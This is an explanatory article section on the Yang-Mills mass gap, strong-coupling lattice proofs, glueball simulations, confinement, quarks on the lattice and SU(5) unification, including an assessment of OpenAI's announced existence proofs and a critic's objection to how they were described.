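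The gap is called a mass gap because, in relativity, a particle of mass $m$ and momentum $\mathbf p$ has energy $\sqrt{m^2+\mathbf p^2}$, which is at least $m$. In infinite space $\mathbf p$ can take any value, so the energies of a single particle fill the range from $m$ upwards. Photons have $m=0$, so their energies come arbitrarily close to zero, and electromagnetism without charges has no gap.

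### One rate of decay for all correlations

The gap also shows up in the Euclidean theory. Let $F$ be a quantity at positive times with average zero, and let $U_t$ shift it later by a time $t$. The reconstruction of the Hilbert space gives

$$\langle(\Theta F)\,U_tF\rangle=(F,e^{-tH}F)=\int e^{-tE}\,d\mu(E) ,$$

where $\mu$ records how much of the state $F$ has each energy $E$. These weights are non-negative and add up to $\|F\|^2$. If there is a gap, all the weight lies at $\Delta$ or above, so the correlation is at most $e^{-\Delta t}\|F\|^2$.

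Conversely, suppose the correlation is at most $Ce^{-\Delta t}$ for every $t$. If $F$ had some weight $w>0$ at energies below $\Delta-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon>0$, the integral would be at least $we^{-(\Delta-\epsilon)t}$. Then $we^{\epsilon t}\le C$ for all $t$, which fails for large $t$. If the bound holds for enough quantities $F$ to approximate every state orthogonal to the vacuum, $H$ has no spectrum between 0 and $\Delta$ and no second vacuum.

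The constant $C$ may depend on $F$, but the rate $\Delta$ must be the same for every $F$. In electromagnetism, for example, one can choose an $F$ that creates only photons with momentum above some $k>0$. The correlation of this $F$ decays at least as fast as $e^{-kt}$. But $k$ can be as small as one likes, so no single rate works for all $F$.

### Why short distances do not settle the question

Take a correlation function with a gap, at zero spatial momentum, and add a small constant weight $\epsilon$ at every energy between 0 and $\Delta$. The correlation changes by

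$$\epsilon\int_0^\Delta e^{-E\tau}\,dE=\epsilon\,\frac{1-e^{-\Delta\tau}}{\tau} .$$

As $\tau\to0$ the change approaches $\epsilon\Delta$, which is finite, while the correlation of $\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$ goes to infinity, so the leading behavior at short distances stays the same. At large $\tau$ the change falls only as $\epsilon/\tau$, so it eventually exceeds any decaying exponential, and there is no longer a gap. The correlation is an analytic function, so exact knowledge of it over a short interval would determine it everywhere, but estimates with errors do not.

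The logarithm and the other tests that identify the theory as Yang-Mills theory concern this leading behavior. They say nothing about the gap.

Asymptotic freedom does not imply a gap either. SU(3) theory with 16 kinds of massless quark is also asymptotically free, though only just. According to the two-loop formula, its coupling levels off near $g^2=0.5$ at large distances. Physicists expect correlations at these distances to fall as powers of the distance, so the theory should have no gap.

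In pure Yang-Mills theory the coupling grows with distance and does not level off at a weak value. For SU(3) with $g^2=0.1$ at the starting spacing, the one-loop formula gives $g^2=1$ after 93 doublings of the distance and an infinite coupling after about 10 more. The formula reaches infinity at a distance of roughly $1/\Lambda$, which is also roughly the size of the lightest particle.

Balaban's estimates fail well before that point. At $g^2=1$, the logarithm in the large-field weight $e^{-\text{const}\cdot(\ln 1/g^2)^{2r}}$ is zero, so the weight is 1 and large fields are no longer rare. The crude bounds may still be enough for existence, but they limit the size of a correlation without showing how fast it decays.

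### Gaps that belong to the box

Every theory discussed here has a gap in a small enough box. In a box of side $\ell$ whose opposite faces are joined, a photon that is not constant in space has a wavelength of at most $\ell$, so its energy is at least $2\pi/\ell$. For a one-metre box, this minimum is about $1.2\times10^{-6}$ electronvolts. Doubling $\ell$ halves the minimum, and in infinite space it is zero.

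Yang-Mills theory in a small box has a gap for a different reason. Its lowest states involve fields that are constant in space, for which only the commutator term in the curvature contributes to the potential energy. Write $q=\ell A$ for the size of such a field. Up to numerical factors, its energy is

$$E\sim\frac1\ell\left(\frac{g^2}{q^2}+\frac{q^4}{g^2}\right) .$$

The first term is the kinetic energy that a field confined to a range $q$ must have because of the uncertainty principle. The sum is smallest near $q\sim g^{2/3}$, which gives energies of order $g^{2/3}/\ell$. Constant fields that commute with each other have no potential energy of their own, but fluctuations around them add enough to keep the energy levels discrete. Martin Lüscher turned this picture into a systematic calculation in 1983.

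The calculation works in a small box because the coupling $g(\ell)$ is weak there. The coupling grows with the box, and the method fails around $\ell\sim1/\Lambda$. The infinite theory has a gap only if the lowest energy levels off at a positive value as the box grows, and the small-box formula does not show that it does.

The decay bound must also hold in the infinite-volume limit. If correlations are at most $Ce^{-\Delta t}$ in every box, with the same $C$ and $\Delta$, the infinite-volume theory satisfies the same bound. But if the rate in a box of size $\ell$ is only $1/\ell$, then $e^{-t/\ell}$ tends to 1 as the box grows, and the bound no longer implies any decay. OpenAI's proof covers infinite volume, but existence does not require a uniform rate, and the clustering axiom requires only that correlations approach their limiting values, however slowly.

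### Proofs at strong coupling

On a lattice with fixed spacing, the mass gap has been proved when the coupling is strong enough. Then $1/g^2$ is small, and one can expand the weight $e^{-S}$ in powers of it. Each power adds a factor of the trace of a plaquette. The average of a single link matrix is zero, so a term contributes only if its plaquettes leave no link unmatched.

To correlate two parallel plaquettes that face each other $n$ cells apart, the cheapest surviving term joins them with a square tube. The tube has four sides and so contains $4n$ plaquettes. For SU($N$) with $N\ge3$, each contributes a factor of about $u=1/(Ng^2)$, and the correlation is roughly

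$$u^{4n}=e^{-4n\ln(1/u)} .$$

This is exponential decay at a rate of $4\ln(1/u)$ per cell. Osterwalder and Seiler proved in 1978 that the expansion converges at strong coupling, with bounds that do not depend on the size of the box.

Douglas completed the Lean proof of such a result in *lgt* on 4 May 2026. It follows lecture notes by Chatterjee and uses a method that Roland Dobrushin introduced in 1968. The method fixes all the links except one and measures how much changing a neighbouring link can alter the probabilities for that one. In four dimensions a link shares plaquettes with 18 others. If their combined influence on it is at most some $\alpha<1$, an influence that must pass through $k$ links in succession shrinks like $\alpha^k$.

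For the gauge group U($n$) in $d$ dimensions, the theorem bounds the connected correlation of two plaquettes, meaning the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

$$\big|\langle\mathrm{Re\,tr}\,U_p\;\mathrm{Re\,tr}\,U_q\rangle_c\big|\le\frac{32\,n^2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\;e^{-m\,D(p,q)},\qquad m=\tfrac12\ln\frac1\alpha .$$

$D$ is the distance in cells, counted along the lattice directions. The factor ½ appears because a link and its neighbour can be up to two units apart. The bound is the same for every box. The code contains no `sorry` and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate checking tool from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, also accepted both main theorems. The theorems are stated for U($n$), and extending them to SU($n$) requires some additional code.

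The theorem requires $\beta<1/\big(32n(d-1)\big)$, where $\beta=2/g^2$ in Wilson's action. In four dimensions this means

$$g^2>192\,n ,$$

or $g^2>576$ for three-by-three matrices. Simulations with Wilson's action at a spacing of about 0.1 femtometres use $g^2\approx1$, and the continuum limit needs $g\to0$. So the correct tuning of the coupling leaves the theorem's range long before the lattice becomes fine.

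Shrinking the cells while staying inside the range leaves only the vacuum in the limit. With $\alpha=1/2$, the guaranteed decay rate is about 0.35 per cell. At a spacing of 0.01 femtometres, one femtometre spans 100 cells, so the exponential factor over that distance is $e^{-35}$. At a tenth of that spacing, it is $e^{-347}$.

A gap at strong coupling can close at weaker coupling, as it does in electromagnetism. The case $n=1$ of Douglas's theorem is the U(1) lattice theory, whose variables are phases, and it has a gap for $g^2>192$. Jürg Fröhlich and Thomas Spencer proved in 1982 that in four dimensions this theory has massless photons at weak coupling, so the gap closes somewhere in between. Simulations of SU(2) and SU(3) show no such transition, but a proof of a mass gap has to exclude one.

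A natural plan is to start at weak coupling, average repeatedly until the coupling is strong, and then apply a theorem like Douglas's. The *lgt* library contains tools for carrying decay on a coarse lattice back to a fine one in simpler models, though several steps are still hypotheses. For Yang-Mills theory, two obstacles remain. Neither the weak-coupling nor the strong-coupling expansion works at intermediate couplings, and Douglas proved his theorem for Wilson's action, which the averaged theory no longer has. Decay strong enough to make the edge of a large box irrelevant would also show that the infinite-volume limit is unique.

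### The mass of the lightest glueball

The best evidence for a gap in the continuum theory comes from simulations. Pure Yang-Mills theory has no quarks, so its particles consist of the gauge field alone. Physicists call them glueballs. To find the lightest, they choose a gauge-invariant combination of small loops, subtract its average, measure its correlation $C(t)$ at different times, and compute

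$$E(t)=\frac1a\ln\frac{C(t)}{C(t+a)} .$$

$C(t)$ is a sum of exponentials with positive weights, so $E(t)$ never increases with $t$ when it is computed from exact averages. As $t$ grows, $E(t)$ approaches the lowest energy among the states that the chosen loops can create.

Statistical noise makes the measurement difficult. For a particle of 1,650 MeV, the signal falls to about 1.5 per cent of its initial size after half a femtometre and to 0.02 per cent after a whole one, while the noise hardly changes. The loops therefore have to resemble the glueball closely enough for $E(t)$ to level off while the signal is still measurable.

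In 1999 Colin Morningstar and Mike Peardon found a mass of $1730\pm50\pm80$ MeV for the lightest SU(3) glueball, where the second error comes from converting lattice units to MeV. In 2020 Andreas Athenodorou and Michael Teper obtained $1653\pm26$ MeV, which agrees within the errors. They found a mass of $2376\pm32$ MeV for the next glueball, which has spin 2.

Values in MeV depend on a convention, because nature contains no pure Yang-Mills theory to compare with. Ratios do not have this problem. If $\sigma$ is the string tension, the energy per unit length of the field between two distant heavy quarks, Athenodorou and Teper found

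$$\frac{m}{\sqrt\sigma}=3.405\pm0.021 .$$

The same ratio shows how far the strong-coupling theorems are from the continuum. At strong coupling, a Wilson loop must be filled by a full sheet of plaquettes, each contributing a factor $u$, so $\sigma a^2\approx\ln(1/u)$. To lowest order the ratio is then $4\sqrt{\ln(1/u)}$, which is about 10.9 at $g^2=576$. This value changes with $g$, whereas in the continuum limit it must be fixed.

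A massless particle would show up in simulations as energies that fall as the box grows. In a box 4 femtometres wide, its lowest non-zero momentum would give it an energy of about 310 MeV, far below the glueball mass. Simulations could still miss a light state that the chosen loops rarely create, and no finite set of boxes and spacings proves anything about the limit. But after decades of calculations with many kinds of loop, a gapless theory would be very surprising.

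Antipov also cites experiments as evidence, but they are less direct because real matter contains quarks. The lightest strongly interacting particle is the pion, at 135 MeV, and its mass depends on the masses of its quarks.

### Confinement is a different property

Confinement means that quarks never appear alone. When a quark and an antiquark move apart, the field between them forms a narrow tube that stores more energy the further it stretches. In the real world, as Antipov explains, the stored energy eventually creates a new quark-antiquark pair, leaving two composite particles instead of two free quarks.

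In the pure theory, where no quarks can appear, confinement is defined precisely to mean that the average of a large Wilson loop falls exponentially with the loop's area. This describes the energy of heavy charges placed in the field from outside, whereas the mass gap concerns the field's states without those charges.

Confinement and a mass gap can each occur without the other. With two or more kinds of massless quarks, physicists expect confinement but no gap, because the pions are massless. For the exceptional group $G_2$, they expect a gap even though the area law fails for large loops. Three $G_2$ gluons can together neutralize a quark's charge, so the flux tube breaks even in the pure theory. The Clay problem requires a gap for every compact simple group, including $G_2$, so a proof for all these groups cannot rely on the area law.

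Chatterjee proved in 2021 that a lattice theory with a group such as SU(2) or SU(3) confines if its correlations decay exponentially whatever the conditions at the edge of the box. The proof depends on matrices other than the identity that commute with every matrix in the group, such as $-1$ in SU(2), and $G_2$ has no such matrices.

### Claims of a gap and the Clay prize

Several papers in 2026 addressed the mass gap itself. *Reflection-Positive Construction of a Four-Dimensional SU(N) Yang-Mills Theory with Mass Gap* (2026), from June, claims both a gap and confinement. As its introduction rightly states, a full solution must control the large-distance regime well enough to carry the gap and the area law to the continuum limit. But on 1 December, Antipov still described the gap as unproved. Even in three dimensions, where $g^2$ has the units of a mass and could set the size of the gap directly,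 *Towards a Proof of Mass Gap in 3d Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), from August, claims only progress towards a proof.

Besides a proof of both halves of the problem, the Clay Institute requires publication, a waiting period of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem but no solution of the Yang-Mills problem. The institute acknowledges that the rules were written when formal verification was much less developed, and stands by their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

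By that standard, even a Lean proof of the gap would not be enough until people understood it.

OpenAI has claimed to prove only that the theory exists. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI said it would not claim the prize for the Navier-Stokes problem. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues mention neither the mass gap nor the prize. If someone later proves a gap for the theory that OpenAI's model constructed, the Clay Institute will have to decide how to divide the credit.

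## Adding quarks and the rest of the Standard Model

Pure Yang-Mills theory has glueballs but no protons, because protons need quarks. Antipov explains that most of a proton's mass comes from the motion and interaction energy of its constituents. The masses of its three quarks add up to only about 1 per cent of the total. Adding quarks to SU(3) Yang-Mills theory gives quantum chromodynamics (QCD). In October OpenAI announced that its model had also proved the existence of QCD and of a unified theory meant to complete the Standard Model.

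### What OpenAI sent and the committee released

DoNews gives OpenAI's dates. The model produced its existence proof for pure Yang-Mills theory on 9 September and the one for QCD on 18 September. Nine days is a short time, which suggests that the QCD proof reuses much of the earlier one. The Lean version that OpenAI finished on 16 October covers the Yang-Mills part. OpenAI described the unified theory as the simplest one that contains all the gauge fields and fermions of the Standard Model. (Fermions are the matter particles: quarks, electrons, neutrinos and their relatives.)

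The files on QCD and the unified theory are in the 25 November batch, which has not been assessed. In the accompanying statement, Douglas and colleagues refer to "various Lean proofs" without saying which results they prove, so it is unclear whether either theory has its own Lean proof. Nobody has yet confirmed that the theorems match the announcement.

### Integrating out the quarks

Two quarks cannot occupy the same state. The path integral expresses this with anticommuting variables, for which $\psi_1\psi_2=-\psi_2\psi_1$ and therefore $\psi^2=0$. Power series in such variables stop after finitely many terms, and integration is an algebraic rule that picks out the term containing every variable. For one pair,

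$$\int d\bar\psi\,d\psi\;e^{-\bar\psi m\psi}=\int d\bar\psi\,d\psi\,(1-\bar\psi m\psi)=m .$$

An ordinary complex variable would give $\pi/m$. For many pairs coupled by a matrix $M$, the result is the determinant of $M$. The QCD action is quadratic in the quark fields, so one can integrate over all the quarks exactly. With $n$ kinds of quark, called flavours, of masses $m_1,\dots,m_n$, the lattice weight becomes

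$$e^{-S(U)}\prod_{f=1}^{n}\det\big(D(U)+m_f\big) .$$

The Dirac operator $D(U)$ moves a quark between sites and multiplies it by the link matrices on the way.

This weight is still positive in the simplest formulation because the eigenvalues of $D$ are imaginary and come in pairs $\pm i\lambda$. Each pair contributes a factor of $(m+i\lambda)(m-i\lambda)=m^2+\lambda^2$. The pairing depends on the strong force acting equally on left-handed and right-handed quarks.

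Balaban's method needs an action made of local terms, but the determinant couples distant links because a light quark can travel around a large loop. The natural remedy is to average the quark fields over blocks along with the gauge field, so that each step integrates out only the short-wavelength part. The exclusion principle helps, as it did in the Gross-Neveu model. Dimock has applied Balaban's method to electrons and photons in three dimensions, but in four dimensions the coupling falls far more slowly.

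The symmetry axiom also needs a minus sign, because the gauge-invariant fields of QCD include products of three quarks, such as the field of the proton. Exchanging two such fields changes the sign of a correlation function.

### Sixteen particles from one

Quarks also cause trouble on the lattice itself. Their action contains a single derivative, which the lattice replaces with the difference between the two neighbours of a site. For a wave of momentum $p$ this gives

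$$\frac{\sin(ap)}{a} ,$$

which is zero at $p=0$, as it should be, and again at $p=\pi/a$, where the wave changes sign from each site to the next. Waves near the second zero behave like another light particle. Four directions give $2^4=16$ particles in place of one.

Wilson removed the extra species by adding the term

$$\frac1a\sum_\mu(1-\cos ap_\mu) .$$

The Wilson term vanishes at $p=0$ but gives a species with $k$ momentum components at $\pi/a$ a mass of $2k/a$, so the 15 unwanted particles become infinitely heavy as $a\to0$. It also breaks chiral symmetry, the freedom to transform left-handed and right-handed massless quarks independently, because a mass term couples the two. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that no local lattice action of the usual kind can remove the unwanted particles and keep this symmetry.

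QCD allows Wilson's mass term because the term respects the SU(3) gauge symmetry, and tuning the quark masses can recover chiral symmetry in the limit. A continuum proof then has to control the masses as well as the coupling through every averaging step. Osterwalder and Seiler's 1978 proof of reflection positivity also covers Wilson's quarks.

### Why SU(3) allows at most 16 flavours

Quarks weaken asymptotic freedom. With $n$ flavours, each halving of the distance raises $1/g^2$ by

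$$\frac{\ln2}{8\pi^2}\Big(11-\frac{2n}{3}\Big) .$$

The 11 is the gluons' contribution, $3\times(4-\tfrac13)$. A quark has half the spin of a gluon, and the magnetic effect is proportional to the square of the spin, so the 4 becomes 1 and the bracket becomes $1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$. Quarks are fermions, so they contribute with the opposite sign.

| Flavours | $11-2n/3$ | Halvings that raise $1/g^2$ by 1 |
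| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 7 | 16.3 |
| 16 | 1/3 | 342 |
| 17 | −1/3 | None; the coupling grows |

Nature has six quark flavours, well within the bound for asymptotic freedom. On the lattice without Wilson's term, however, even two flavours exceed the bound, because each flavour becomes 16 and the resulting 32 destroy asymptotic freedom.

The formula also offers a check on any formal theorem about QCD. Quarks whose masses grow like $1/a$ disappear in the limit along with Wilson's extra species, so pure Yang-Mills theory could satisfy a theorem that allows such masses. A theorem excludes this if it fixes the masses in physical units or requires the coupling to run with the coefficient $11-2n/3$.

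### Left-handed particles

The weak force acts only on left-handed particles (and right-handed antiparticles). Wilson's term mixes left with right, so here it breaks the gauge symmetry itself, and tuning a mass cannot restore it.

Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) describes the way round this. Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger invented "overlap" fermions, which keep only the left-handed particle. Schematically, each one contributes half of a quark's determinant, with a phase:

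$$|\det D(U)|^{1/2}\,e^{i\theta(U)} .$$

The construction leaves $\theta$ open. One has to choose it so that it varies smoothly with the links and does not change under gauge transformations, which is possible only if certain sums over the particles' charges vanish. One of these involves the hypercharge, the charge of the Standard Model's U(1) group. For one generation of matter, with every particle written as a left-handed field, the sum of the cubes is

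$$6\Big(\frac16\Big)^3+3\Big(-\frac23\Big)^3+3\Big(\frac13\Big)^3+2\Big(-\frac12\Big)^3+1^3=0 .$$

The first three terms come from quarks and the last two from the electron and neutrino. Each term alone would ruin the theory.

Even though the charge sums vanish, constructing the phase for the full Standard Model remained an open problem for more than 25 years. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig 2026) constructs it for lattice fields whose plaquettes are all close enough to the identity, by comparing the left-handed states at successive lattice spacings. Nathaniel Craig had a strategy but could not prove that it covered every case, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof. *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (Witten 2026) describes a variant that extends the lattice field smoothly into the space between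 the sites and couples it to continuum fermions. This variant works for any set of particles whose charge sums vanish. A computer could in principle carry out the calculation, but the usual simulation methods fail because the weight is not positive.

This work is separate from OpenAI's existence proofs and defines the theory on a lattice without taking the spacing to zero, but it shows difficulties that a continuum proof for left-handed particles would face. With complex weights, the total $Z$ could vanish, which is impossible with positive weights. The overlap operator also weakly connects distant sites, so the short argument for reflection positivity, which splits the lattice between neighbouring layers, does not carry over directly.

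### Why the Standard Model needs a completion

A theory defined on a lattice still needs a continuum limit. The table gives approximate values of the Standard Model's three gauge couplings at a distance of about 0.002 femtometres, which corresponds to the mass of the Z boson. The U(1) coupling is normalized as in unified theories.

| Group | $1/g^2$ | Change per halving of the distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
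| SU(3) | 0.68 | +0.061 |
| SU(2) | 2.36 | +0.028 |
| U(1) | 4.70 | −0.036 |

The U(1) field carries no charge, so nothing offsets the screening by matter. In the one-loop formula, its $1/g^2$ reaches zero after about 130 halvings, which makes the coupling infinite. This hardly matters in practice, since physicists expect gravity to alter the physics after about 57 halvings. But a continuum limit has no shortest distance. For any starting coupling on the lattice, the formula implies that the U(1) coupling at a fixed distance goes to zero as the spacing shrinks, just as in $\varphi^4$ theory. A limit with strong coupling at short distances is conceivable, since the formula is unreliable there, but nobody has found one.

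The Higgs field raises the same problem more directly. It has four real components and a $\varphi^4$ interaction, and without other forces its continuum limit should be free. The top quark, however, pushes the Higgs self-coupling down at short distances. With the measured masses, most calculations find that the coupling turns negative somewhere above $10^{10}$ GeV, which would make the vacuum unstable or at best very long-lived. A proof needs an interaction that weakens steadily at short distances, and neither behaviour provides one.

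### A single larger group

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow noticed that the three groups fit inside SU(5). It has 24 gauge fields: the 12 of the Standard Model and 12 more that turn quarks into electrons or neutrinos. The 15 left-handed fields of a generation fill a set of five and a set of ten. Hypercharge becomes a matrix in SU(5), proportional to

$$\mathrm{diag}\Big(-\frac13,-\frac13,-\frac13,\frac12,\frac12\Big) ,$$

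so at very short distances there is no separate U(1) coupling left to grow. For $m$ generations, the number that replaces $11-2n/3$ is

$$c=\frac{55}{3}-\frac{4m}{3} ,$$

which is $43/3$ for the three known generations and stays positive up to 13. SU(5) with ordinary matter is thus more strongly asymptotically free than pure SU(3).

The difficulty is getting back to the Standard Model. Something has to break SU(5) down to the three smaller groups at short distances, and then break the electroweak part at the distance where the W and Z bosons get their masses. The usual models do this with scalar fields, which bring back $\varphi^4$ interactions. A scalar's self-coupling $\lambda$ can still go to zero at short distances if it stays proportional to the gauge coupling, $\lambda=kg^2$. For one five-component scalar with potential $\lambda|\varphi|^4$, and ignoring its coupling to fermions, the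 one-loop equations require

$$36k^2-(28.8-2c)\,k+3.96=0 .$$

This has a positive solution only if $c$ is at most about 2.5. With three generations and the scalar, $c$ is about 14.2. It would take 12 generations to slow the gauge coupling enough, and a realistic model has more scalars and more couplings to control.

The alternative is to leave out scalars and hope that strong interactions between the fermions break the symmetry. An existence proof doesn't have to show that they do.

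OpenAI's unified theory seems to omit scalar fields. On 25 November, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' network Mathstodon, quoted a critic who had looked through the released files. The critic said the files describe an SU(5) construction with no Higgs field and no symmetry breaking at either stage, and called OpenAI's phrase "a unified completion of the Standard Model" "simply fraudulent".

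If the description is right, the objection to the phrase is strong. In unbroken SU(5), electrons belong to the same set of five as quarks, so the strong force would act on both equally, and there would be no atoms. Such a theory does not reproduce the Standard Model at accessible energies. This evidence does not establish fraud, however. OpenAI's description, as DoNews reported it, promised the Standard Model's gauge fields and fermions, but not the Higgs field. A rigorous four-dimensional gauge theory with left-handed fermions would also be remarkable under a more modest name.

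### Existence is not evidence about nature

Even for a complete SU(5) model with working symmetry breaking, a proof that it exists mathematically would not be evidence that it describes nature. By the same one-loop reasoning, theories that don't describe nature should exist too, such as SU(5) with 13 generations and SU(7) with no matter.

Experiments count against the simplest SU(5) model. Its 12 extra gauge fields let a proton decay, for example into a positron and a pion. By the end of the 1980s, detectors had ruled out the decay rate the model predicts, and the lower limit on the proton's lifetime for this decay is now above $10^{34}$ years. A single SU(5) coupling also requires the three couplings to agree at nearly the same distance, and they do not quite do so. Extrapolating the table gives U(1) and SU(2) equal strength after about 37 halvings, U(1) and SU(3) after 41, and SU(2) and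 SU(3) after 50. Extra particles could bring the couplings together, but no experiment has found any.
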